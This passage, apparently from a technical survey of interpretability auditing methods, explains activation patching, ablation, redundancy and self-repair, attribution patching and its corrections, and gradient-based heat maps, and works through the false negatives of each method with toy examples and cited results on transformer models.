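The same formula covers a set of components if the intervention overwrites all of them at once.

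The choice of replacement matters. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Patching moves it from 3 to 1, and mean ablation moves it to about 2. Zero ablation pushes it beyond the false value, to a level that neither statement produces. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta=n(x')-n(x)$, then writing in the value $v$ gives a dose of

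$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and $-1$ swaps the two activations. Zero ablation gives a dose of $-2$ in the example. If the two activations are close together, $\Delta$ is small, and even mean ablation can give an extreme dose.

Other scores are judged against ablation and patching because these tests run the actual network. They don't assume that the output is smooth or linear, and they include how later layers respond. So Kramár and colleagues treat patching as the ground truth when they evaluate gradient approximations. The drawback is that each activation needs its own run, and Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt.

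### When two components do the same job

Let the output be $\max(a,b)$ with $a=b=1$. Ablating either input by setting it to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input is still 1. Ablating both lowers the output by 1. Ablating either input alone also has no effect on a model that always outputs 1, so single ablation has a blind spot and cannot distinguish the two models. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls the first case overdetermination and argues that interventions systematically miss causes that are simultaneous and similar.

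Patching in the opposite direction can help. "Noising" puts a value from the reference run into the working run, the one that shows the behaviour, and "denoising" puts a value from the working run into the reference run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares the two on OR and AND gates. In the table, every part equals 1 in the working run and 0 in the reference run.

| Output | Drop from noising $a$ | Rise from denoising $a$ |
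|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$, an OR gate | 0 | 1 |
| $\min(a,b)$, an AND gate | 1 | 0 |
| $a+b$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(\max(a,b),\max(c,d))$ | 0 | 0 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that noising cannot recover a complete OR gate and denoising cannot recover a complete AND gate. An auditor who uses both will find every part in the first three rows. Both fail on the last row, because noising $a$ in the working run has no effect while $b$ is intact, and restoring $a$ in the reference run has no effect without $c$ or $d$.

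Redundancy also misleads automated searches for circuits, the subsets of components thought to produce a behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested three search methods on a small network containing an OR gate, and none found both inputs. One of them, ACDC, discards the first input it examines because removing it changes nothing, then keeps the second because the output now depends on it. The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but deleting that circuit from the full model would leave the behaviour in place, because the discarded input would still produce it.

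### Compensation in trained models

In 2022, Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-2 small has backup attention heads. They studied indirect object identification, a task that uses sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then hands someone a drink. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads took over part of the copying.

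McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared a layer's direct effect, which is what it contributes to the output scores with all other layers held fixed, with the total effect of ablating it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, even though disruption to later layers would be expected to make it larger. After they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more, and late layers that normally dampen the leading answer dampened it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together offset about 70% of the drop in the answer's score.

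Their toy model shows how compensation can hide a component completely. As in the earlier example $y=p+(1-p)\,b$ with $p=b=1$, setting $p$ to zero makes $b$ supply the output, so the ablation effect of $p$ is zero. In Chinchilla the compensation was only partial, so ablation still gave some indication of importance.

Part of the compensation happens without any backup component. Language models rescale their activations to a standard size before computing the output, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. In one small model, zeroing a head that pushed the output towards the right answer could even push the output further towards it.

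Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent self-repair comes from components that were already active. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judging statements true or false. One or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Many later components counteracted those neurons in the intact model, and did so less in proportion to how much of the signal the researchers removed. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable linear response, and 52 of those counteracted the neurons in this way. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response the researchers checked.

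The distinction matters to an auditor because ablating an active counterweight changes the output, whereas ablating an idle backup does not. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found a mixture in GPT-2 small. They measured each head's effect on the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. After they ablated the name movers, the effect of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31, roughly as expected of an idle backup. Another head went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping by 0.24, as a counterweight might. Three others that Wang and colleagues had labelled as backups had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated.

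A main component can look minor under one form of patching. One name mover head had an effect of 2.575 under denoising, the largest of all 144 heads, but only 0.294 under noising, where it ranked twelfth. Denoising, however, showed almost no effect for most of the heads that detect the repeated name.

Gong and colleagues search for backups by removing the primary components and then remeasuring the rest. On the indirect-object task, their ranking placed a true backup above a non-backup 94% of the time when they removed the correct name movers. When they removed random sets of heads that did similar damage, the figure was 43%, no better than chance. The method therefore requires knowing which mechanism the backup compensates for.

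### The cost of testing groups

Without that knowledge, an auditor has to search through groups. Let $Y(C)$ be the output after patching the set $C$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the set's effect splits into single effects and interactions:

$$Y(\varnothing)-Y(C)=\sum_{n\in C}\big[Y(\varnothing)-Y(\{n\})\big]+\sum_{T\subseteq C,\;|T|\ge2}\mathrm{xINT}(T).$$

The term $\mathrm{xINT}(T)$ is what group $T$ contributes beyond all its smaller subgroups. For $\max(a,b)$, the single effects are zero and the interaction is 1. If any one of $k$ components is enough to produce the output, every term is zero except the one for all $k$, so testing every group of up to $k-1$ components would find no effect.

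The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 481 million groups of five. For a single prompt, the 2.7 billion neuron activations in the Chinchilla example form about $3.6\times10^{18}$ pairs.

Patching large blocks takes fewer runs but can hide the effects of individual components. Patching a block that contains only some of the redundant components has no effect, and effects within a block can cancel. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads lowered the score difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit. The other 118 heads raised the score difference while the circuit was intact, but pushed the model towards the wrong name once the circuit was ablated.

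Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much single patches leave undetermined when one component feeds another. Suppose that $b$ normally equals $ma+c$, and that $a_0$ is the usual value of $a$. Patching the first component moves the state along the line $b=ma+c$. Patching the second leaves $a=a_0$. The interaction

$$(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$$

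is zero in both cases, so adding any multiple of it to the model's response changes no single-patch result. If the response is a polynomial of degree at most $d$ in $k$ activations, it has $\binom{d+k}{k}$ coefficients. Single patches fix only $1+kd$ independent combinations of them when all the connections are linear. For cubic responses that is 7 out of 10 with two components and 16 out of 56 with five, which leaves 30% and 71.4% undetermined.

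Real connections are not perfectly linear. In 185 runs on three language models, single patches were never completely blind to a cubic interaction. But the interaction that the connection predicted was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, under joint patching in 171 of the runs. Visibility does not show that the interaction is large, so Kadu and colleagues also measured one directly. If $Y(u,v)$ is the output with replacements $u$ and $v$ in the two components, and 0 means that a component keeps its original value, they compute

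$$Y(u,v)-Y(u,0)-Y(0,v)+Y(0,0).$$

This is zero when the second component has the same effect whether or not the first has changed. For heads in the indirect-object circuit, it was typically 2.62% of the second head's effect, but the largest value in a typical run was 17.4%. The effects of changing each of these heads alone therefore nearly added up to the effect of changing both, at least when the second head's output was set by hand rather than recomputed.

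### Dependence on the reference prompt

If $n(x)=n(x')$, patching writes back the value that was already there, so the effect is exactly zero however much the network relies on $n$. A component that represents "this sentence asks for a location" may have the same value on the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts, in which case patching between them would reveal nothing about its role. The same applies to a component that detects a hidden trigger if neither prompt contains the trigger.

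In the indirect-object task, noising ranks one of the heads that support repetition detection second out of 144 when the reference prompt replaces the names with three different ones, so that no name repeats. The same head falls out of the top 26 if the reference only swaps the two names, because the repetition remains.

Even a reference that changes the component may not change the output. If the output is $h^2$, replacing $h=1$ with $h=-1$ has no effect, while replacing it with zero lowers the output by 1. Raskutti and colleagues define causal irrelevance over every pair of values, but a patch compares only one pair per prompt.

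### Averaging over prompts

The contribution $c(n)$ is the absolute value of the average effect, so a component that raises the output by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half scores zero. Averaging absolute effects would give 2, but it would not help with rare effects. An effect of 5 on one prompt in a thousand would still average only 0.005. Kramár and colleagues observed components that mattered for only a single prompt, for example because they responded to a particular name. Keeping the effect on each prompt, or at least the largest effect, would preserve this information.

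Common effects also vary across prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact effects for every edge (a connection between components) in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and a task about comparing years. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. If the mean effect were 1 and the standard deviation 0.5, a hundred independent prompts would estimate the mean to within about 0.1, but the mean would still be a poor guide to the effect on any one prompt. If the effects were normally distributed, about 2% would have the opposite sign.

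### Learned directions can inflate an effect

An auditor who gets a zero from patching a whole activation might look for a smaller part that does have an effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by training a direction and copying only the part of the activation along it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared DAS with copying the whole activation at 18,221 locations in six small models. The learned part had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of them.

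A two-dimensional example explains how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two prompts' activations and $w$ the slope of the output. To first order, patching along a unit direction $d$ changes the output by $(w^\top d)(d^\top\Delta)$. Take

$$\Delta=(1,0),\qquad w=(0,1),\qquad d=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1).$$

The whole patch has effect $w^\top\Delta=0$, because the prompts differ only in the first coordinate and the output depends only on the second. But patching along $d$ has effect $\tfrac12$, because it also changes the second coordinate. Patching along the perpendicular direction has effect $-\tfrac12$, so the two effects add up to the whole patch's effect of zero.

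Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to the training objective. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as switching the prompt. DAS trained to make the target answer as likely as possible typically produced 1.64 to 3 times that effect, depending on the model. When DAS started from the same directions but was trained to match the effect of switching the prompt, it typically came within 3%.

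Therefore, if whole-state patching has no effect on a set of prompts, that result still holds even when a learned direction has an effect on the same prompts. The direction may still suggest where to look next. In the example, any input that moved the second coordinate would change the output, and the auditor could search for such an input.

### What a zero effect supports

If the output does not depend on a component, patching that component has zero effect. This is a one-way null guarantee for functional irrelevance, so a non-zero effect proves that the output depends on the component. A zero effect shows only that replacing this component alone, with this value, did not change the measured output on these inputs. If the auditor reports only an average, a zero means only that the change was zero on average.

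The auditor can support a broader claim by using other reference prompts, patching components jointly and patching in both directions. Kadu and colleagues recommend recording the internal states that each intervention produces as well as the outputs, because those states determine which explanations the experiment could have distinguished. The auditor needs to address unpatched components separately, either by putting statistical bounds on what the search missed or by using gradient estimates that cover all of them at once.

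## Gradient scores and attribution patching

When patching every component would take too much compute, an auditor can estimate the effect of each patch from gradients. After the network processes a prompt, a backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back to the input to compute the slope of the output with respect to every activation. A single backward pass therefore covers every component.

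### Three scores from the same slopes

As before, $F$ is the output of interest, $n(x)$ a component's activation on prompt $x$, and $x'$ the reference prompt. The plain gradient score is the size of the slope, $|\partial F/\partial n|$. For image classifiers, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, describe ranking pixels by this number as a fundamental attribution technique. Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the activation itself, $n\cdot\partial F/\partial n$. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2022, multiplies it by the change that a patch would make:

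$$\hat\Delta(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^\top\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x}.$$

This is a first-order Taylor estimate. Write $\delta=n(x')-n(x)$ for the change, and $F(n+\delta)$ for the output when the patch changes this component and the later layers respond. Then

$$F(n+\delta)-F(n)=\nabla F\cdot\delta+\text{terms of second and higher order in }\delta .$$

Activation patching measures the left-hand side. Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right, which amounts to replacing the rest of the network with its linear approximation at the current activation. If the replacement value is zero, then $\delta=-n$, so gradient times input is attribution patching's estimate of the effect of zero ablation, with the sign reversed.

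The two-input network from the start, $f(x)=3\max(0,\,x_1-2x_2)$, shows when the estimate is right.

| Input | Intervention | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(4,1)$ | set $x_2$ to 0 | $+6$ | $+6$ |
| $(4,1)$ | set $x_1$ to 0 | $-12$ | $-6$ |
| $(1,1)$ | set $x_2$ to 0 | $0$ | $+3$ |

In the first row, the neuron stays on throughout, so the tangent matches the function exactly. In the second row, the neuron switches off partway, and the estimate is twice the true effect. The last row is a false negative because the neuron is off until the intervention turns it on.

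Kramár and colleagues propose using attribution patching as a filter, then patching the components with the largest estimates to check them. This corrects overestimates, but it skips components with estimates near zero, even if their true effects are large. The filter needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, regardless of the number of components. For many pairs, the researchers average the absolute values of the estimates.

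### Saturation

The simplest false negative comes from a function that has levelled off. Take

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x),$$

which equals $x$ below 1 and stays at 1 above it. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient, gradient times input and attribution patching all give zero. Yet moving $x$ to 0 changes the output by $-1$. A model that always outputs 1 gets the same three scores, which makes the pair a blind spot. More audit inputs do not help if all of them have $x>1$.

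Attention heads saturate in the same way. At each position, a head compares a query vector with the key vectors of the positions it can read, which gives a score $s_t$ for each position $t$. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one,

$$a_t=\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}},$$

and the head outputs the average of the positions' value vectors under these weights. If only $s_t$ changes, the slope of $a_t$ is $a_t(1-a_t)$, which is close to zero whenever the weight is close to 0 or 1.

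Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.999 on one word, and a patch to that word's key lowers its attention score by 10. The slope of the weight with respect to the score is about 0.001, so the first-order estimate is that the weight falls by 0.01. It actually falls to 0.043. Attribution patching therefore understates the change in attention by a factor of almost 100, because the weight starts so close to 1. If the weight instead starts at 0.5 and the score rises by 10, the method overstates the change. It estimates an increase of 2.5, although the weight can rise by only 0.5. A check by patching would catch this second error.

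### Cancellation between direct and indirect effects

A component can influence the output directly and also through later components. Let $n$ add its activation to the output, and let a later component $m$ mostly subtract it again:

$$F=n+m,\qquad m=-n+0.1\,n^2 .$$

If a patch moves $n$ from 0 to 1, the direct effect is $+1$, the indirect effect is $-0.9$ and the total is $0.1$. At $n=0$ the slope of $m$ is $-1$, so attribution patching estimates the indirect effect as $-1$, an error of 11%, and the total as exactly zero.

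Patching would have found this component, because its total effect is 0.1. If a backup had fully compensated for it, the total effect would have been zero. A gradient estimate is unreliable when two large effects nearly cancel, because a small error in either one can exceed the net effect.

### The AtP* repairs

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed a repair for each failure and called the combined method AtP*.

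To correct for saturation, they compute the softmax exactly instead of approximating it. To score a query, they combine the query from the reference prompt with the original keys, compute the new attention weights, and multiply the change in the weights by the output's slope with respect to those weights. In the example above, this step would use the true fall of 0.956 in place of 0.01. Keys are harder to handle because every later position uses them, but an efficient algorithm processes all keys together. The whole correction takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the network. Everything after the softmax is still approximated linearly.

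The repair for cancellation is GradDrop. It computes the attribution-patching estimate once for each of the network's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer. With $\hat\Delta_{-\ell}(n)$ for the estimate when layer $\ell$ is blocked, the score for one pair of prompts is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat\Delta_{-\ell}(n)\big| .$$

In the toy example, blocking the layer that contains $m$ leaves only the direct effect, which is 1, and blocking any other layer gives 0. The GradDrop score in a 12-layer network is therefore $1/11\approx0.09$. This happens to be close to the true effect of 0.1, but in a 40-layer network the score would be 0.026. GradDrop is therefore better at raising a component from the bottom of a ranking than at measuring its effect.

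GradDrop can also miss a cancellation. Suppose $n$ has no direct effect but feeds two neurons in the same later layer, one contributing $n$ and the other $-n+0.1n^2$. Blocking their layer removes both contributions, and blocking any other layer leaves an estimated total of zero, so the score is still zero.

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the input was a question about which country Barcelona is in, and the replacement activations came from the same question about Beijing. Other tests used the indirect-object task or two unrelated passages of text. The researchers counted the network runs each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the runs used for checking. Plain attribution patching beat every gradient-free alternative they tried, and AtP* improved on it.

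On the Barcelona pair, plain attribution patching ranked many queries and keys of the 12-billion-parameter model far too low. Patching many of these strongly changed the attention weights, as expected from saturation, and recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement among attention components. GradDrop helped with the worst misses among neurons. Two of the three most seriously misranked neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which fits the cancellation account. The third had no direct effect, so its miss must have another cause, perhaps cancellation among indirect paths.

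Cancellation depends heavily on the prompts, so GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs. For neurons in that setting, they recommend plain attribution patching. The study compared rankings and did not assess the accuracy of the estimated effect sizes. Its ground truth was patching one component at a time, so a low score for a redundant component that such patching misses counted as correct. AtP* does not guarantee that it finds every large effect, but patching random subsets of the remaining components can put a statistical bound on what it missed.

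### Estimating the error from curvature

A more recent approach works out how large the error is likely to be and subtracts its main part. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, carry the Taylor expansion one step further. If $\Delta$ is the true patching effect, the error of attribution patching is

$$E=\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta+\Phi(\delta),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation, and $\Phi$ collects the terms of third order and above. The quadratic term measures how much the slope changes along the direction of the patch.

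This curvature belongs to the whole network downstream of the component. For a neuron with input $z$ and activation $a=\phi(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2F}{dz^2}=\frac{dF}{da}\,\phi''(z)+\frac{d^2F}{da^2}\,\phi'(z)^2 .$$

The neuron's own curvature, $\phi''(z)$, appears only in the first term. Zhang and Wang found that the full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Using $\tfrac12\phi''(z)\delta^2$ as a correction produced errors above 750%. But that formula omits the factor $dF/da$, so these errors are weak evidence about how well a properly scaled local correction would work.

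Computing $H$ in full would be impractical, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$. A second backward pass through the quantity $\nabla F\cdot\delta$ supplies it. Zhang and Wang divide the quadratic term by the original estimate to get a reliability score,

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A value far below 1 suggests that attribution patching is accurate. Near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate.

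This reading has a proof behind it, under two premises. The output must be twice continuously differentiable around the straight line from $a$ to $a+\delta$, and the Hessian must not change too fast along it. Formally, some finite constant $L_3$ must satisfy $\lVert H(a+t\delta)-H(a)\rVert\le L_3\,t\,\lVert\delta\rVert$ for every $t$ between 0 and 1. Then $|\Phi(\delta)|\le L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$. If $\hat\Delta$ and $\delta^\top H\delta$ are not zero and

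$$\alpha=\frac{L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3}{3\,|\delta^\top H\delta|}<1,$$

the relative error lies between two multiples of the score:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\tilde R\;\le\;\frac{|E|}{|\hat\Delta|}\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\,\tilde R .$$

The auditor does not know $L_3$. Zhang and Wang estimated it by probing the Hessian at three points along each patch, which can only underestimate $L_3$. With these estimates, the bound on $\Phi$ held for 82% of component–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The failures don't contradict the theorem, but an auditor who relied on the same estimates would sometimes be overconfident.

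When $\delta$ is large, adding the quadratic term can overshoot. The multi-step correction divides the patch into $K$ equal parts and recomputes slope and curvature at the start of each:

$$\hat\Delta_K=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla F(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K}+\frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right],\qquad a_{k-1}=a+\frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta .$$

Under the same premises, the remaining error is at most $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/(6K^2)$, so doubling the number of sub-steps divides the bound by four.

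### The correction on the saturated function

The saturated function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ violates the theorem's premises because its slope jumps at $x=1$. At $x=2$ the slope and the curvature are both zero, so the single-step correction adds nothing and the estimate remains zero. With five sub-steps towards 0, the method evaluates the slope at 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The last two points have slope 1 and each sub-step has length 0.4, so the estimate is $-0.8$, while the true change is $-1$. For any odd number $K$ of sub-steps, the error on this function is exactly $1/K$, which shrinks more slowly than the theorem's $1/K^2$ rate.

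GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that satisfies the premises. Replacing ReLU with GELU in the same function gives quite different results.

| Function, moving from $x=2$ to $x=0$ | True change | Attribution patching | Single-step correction | Five sub-steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with ReLU | $-1$ | $0$ | $0$ | $-0.80$ |
| with GELU | $-1$ | $+0.17$ | $-0.32$ | $-0.996$ |

In the GELU version, attribution patching gives an estimate with the wrong sign, but the reliability score is 2.9, which is high enough to flag the error clearly. Further out on the flat part, the score still flags the error, but the correction fails. Starting from $x=6$, the true change is $-0.84$, while the original estimate and the single-step corrected estimate are both below 0.001 in size, and the score is about 14. An auditor who sees a score this high should patch the component directly, since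 a small corrected estimate is not evidence that the effect is small.

Adding a slight slope to the ReLU version shows how the reliability score can fail. The function $0.1x+1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has slope 0.1 and no curvature at $x=2$. For a patch from $x=2$ to $x=0$, attribution patching estimates a change of $-0.2$, but the true change is $-1.2$. The reliability score is exactly zero, which looks like perfect reliability. In a network built only from linear maps and ReLUs, the curvature is zero almost everywhere, so the score cannot detect any kink the patch would cross.

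Zhang and Wang's procedure works better on the toy example of cancellation. The second derivative there is 0.2, and half of it is exactly the missing effect of 0.1. The score is undefined because the original estimate is zero, but Zhang and Wang treat such cases as infinitely unreliable, so the procedure flags the component and corrects its estimate.

### Results across five model families

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Llama models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is the average error of the estimates for the five components with the largest true patching effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, the replacement activations come from a prompt with one word fragment swapped for a random one. Some results are below.

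| Model and task | Attribution patching | Single-step correction | Five sub-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

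Five sub-steps reduced the error in all thirteen combinations of model and task where the researchers tried them. On Pythia-410M, the single step overshot and doubled the error, and the sub-steps fixed this. But errors on the factual task stayed between 32 and 64% for every model. Averaging the slope over ten points along the patch, as Integrated Gradients does, left Gemma-2-2B with nearly the same error, 40.6%. On such tasks, even the corrected numbers are too rough to replace patching.

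The method can recover a false negative, as it did for one attention head in GPT-2. The head detects repeated names in the indirect-object task, and its patching effect of 0.765 is the seventh largest of 144. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The single-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above Zhang and Wang's warning level of 0.3.

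The score is a useful but imperfect warning of bad estimates. In a sample of 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were right. The false alarms require extra runs, but the 11% of serious errors that it missed matter more for an audit because nobody would follow them up. The score did much better once the researchers excluded the quarter of components with the smallest changes or the smallest effects.

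The correction also had a lower error than AtP* on Pythia-410M, at 1.0% against 2.9% for attention heads and 11.7% against 33.8% for neurons. However, Zhang and Wang tested their own version of AtP*, which is not quite the 2024 method. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas the original blocks gradients through each whole layer in turn.

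A single-step correction takes two backward passes, and $K$ sub-steps take $2K$. To keep this affordable in large models, Zhang and Wang compute the curvature product for all components together and give each component its own part of the result. Component $i$ then receives

$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i+\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j .$$

The terms in the sum are interactions with other components, which do not affect the result of patching $i$ alone. Suppose the output is $x_1x_2$, both inputs are 0, and both replacements are 1. Patching either input alone does not change the output, but this calculation gives each input a score of $\tfrac12$. That score is wrong as an estimate of the effect of single patching, but an auditor may still welcome it because single patching cannot detect this interaction.

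Zhang and Wang also point to a related method, Guided-AP. It patches a few components exactly, learns the pattern in attribution patching's errors on them, and uses that pattern to correct the estimates for the other components.

### Gradient rank and ablation rank in small transformers

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradients with ablation in transformers small enough to test completely, each with four layers and 20 components. Ye trained some to reverse short lists of integers and others to sort them, then tested them on longer lists. The gradient score was the average size of the training loss's gradient with respect to a component's weights, adjusted for the number of weights. It is commonly used to decide which parts of a network to remove, but it isn't attribution patching, because it uses neither activations nor a reference prompt.

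On reversal, the gradient ranking and the ablation ranking had an average correlation of 0.72, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. On sorting, the average was 0.27, and the correlation ranged from $-0.18$ to 0.64 across ten networks that differed only in their random initialization. An auditor could not have known from the gradient ranking alone which of these networks it described well.

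Part of the mismatch comes from differences in gradient scale between layers. In the sorting networks, attention heads in the second layer had gradients more than three times as large as those in the last layer, regardless of where the important computation took place, so the heads that the gradient ranked too low clustered in the last layer. Ranking components within each layer would at least remove this difference.

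Another part of the mismatch counts against ablation. In the sorting networks, removing one of the components that gradients seemed to overrate lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that ratio compares the joint loss with the average single loss instead of the sum, so it overstates how far the effects fail to add up. The joint loss is still large enough to suggest that these components back each other up, and that their high gradient scores reflected real importance that single ablation had underrated. The clearest false negatives for gradients were on reversal, where removing components with low gradients but high ablation effects lowered accuracy by 36.4 points on average.

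### What a gradient does establish

As with patching, a non-zero gradient on a single input proves that the output depends on the component. A zero gradient does not prove independence, because it measures only the effect of very small changes around that input.

However, the gradient is right about those surroundings. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ can move the output by more than $\delta\varepsilon$, or by at most half that. They prove that, for small enough $\delta$, a test based on the gradient always answers correctly. They also prove that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing on the same question.

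The proof fixes the function before choosing $\delta$, because no single $\delta$ works for all differentiable functions. For any $\delta$, some function is flat at the input and turns steep at a distance of $\delta/2$. A single $\delta$ does work for all functions whose second derivative never exceeds $C$ in size. The tangent is then off by at most $C\delta^2/2$ within a distance $\delta$. For $\delta\le\varepsilon/(2C)$, this error is at most $\delta\varepsilon/4$, and checking whether the slope exceeds $\tfrac34\varepsilon$ separates the two cases perfectly.

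Auditors usually ask about larger changes, such as whether removing a watermark would alter a diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues tested changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. Gradients did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but were close to guessing on images.

The gradient is local, which also explains the well-known complaint that it gives false positives. Shah and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless pattern in the other. They placed the digit in the top or bottom half at random. The classifiers were almost always right, and erasing the pattern hardly ever changed a prediction, yet the gradient highlighted both halves. It highlighted only the top half when the digit was always there.

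For a simplified version of this task, they prove that an idealised, infinitely wide network can have gradients of equal size at every position where the signal might appear, and zero gradient everywhere else. In this network, the gradients would mislead someone who wants to know which part of a particular picture decided the prediction, but a single input would be enough to give an auditor the complete list of positions where the signal might appear.

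## Heat maps that ignore part of the network

The gradient of an image classifier usually looks like noise when plotted as an image. Researchers have tried to get cleaner heat maps by changing the rules of the backward pass, and the resulting maps often outline the object in the image. But some of these changes remove information about the network's later layers. A model that uses a feature can then get almost the same map as one that detects the feature but gives it no weight in the decision.

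### What the changed rules pass backwards

The ordinary backward pass to the pixels multiplies its signal by the weights at each linear layer and blocks it at each ReLU where the neuron was off. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) compares this with two altered rules. DeconvNet blocks the signal at a ReLU wherever the signal is negative, whether or not the neuron was on. Guided Backpropagation blocks it wherever the signal is negative or the neuron was off.

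Blocking negative signals creates a simple false negative. Take

$$f(x)=10-3\max(0,\;x_1-2x_2).$$

The neuron affects the output only through a weight of $-3$, so the signal that reaches the neuron is negative on every input. Both altered rules block this signal and give both inputs a score of zero, as they would in a model that always outputs 10. A mechanism that only lowers the output can therefore be missing from the map.

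Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes down the output score instead of a slope. It divides the score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share again, until it reaches the inputs. Let $z_{ij}$ be what unit $i$ contributes to unit $j$ in the next layer, which is its activation times the connecting weight. The basic rule is

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j .$$

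The $z^+$ rule replaces every negative contribution with zero, which gives smoother maps. It is the $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ case of a family of rules that multiply the positive shares by $\alpha$ and subtract the negative shares multiplied by $\beta$, with $\alpha-\beta=1$.

The earlier network $f(x)=3\max(0,\,x_1-2x_2)$ outputs 6 at $(4,1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute 4 and $-2$ to the neuron. The basic rule assigns scores of 12 and $-6$ to $x_1$ and $x_2$, the same as gradient times input. The $z^+$ rule assigns them 6 and 0, although setting $x_2$ to zero would double the output. If inputs cannot be negative, the $z^+$ rule also assigns everything to $x_1$ in the network $3x_1$, which does not use $x_2$. After the usual rescaling, the two networks have identical maps wherever both outputs are positive.

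### How the later layers drop out

In a deep network, the $z^+$ rule has a further problem. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix $Z_l$ without negative entries, whose column $j$ lists the shares that unit $j$ passes down. The map for a class is

$$Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n\,v,$$

where $v$ contains the score of that class and zeros elsewhere. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. For non-negative columns, orthogonal means that they have no non-zero position in common.

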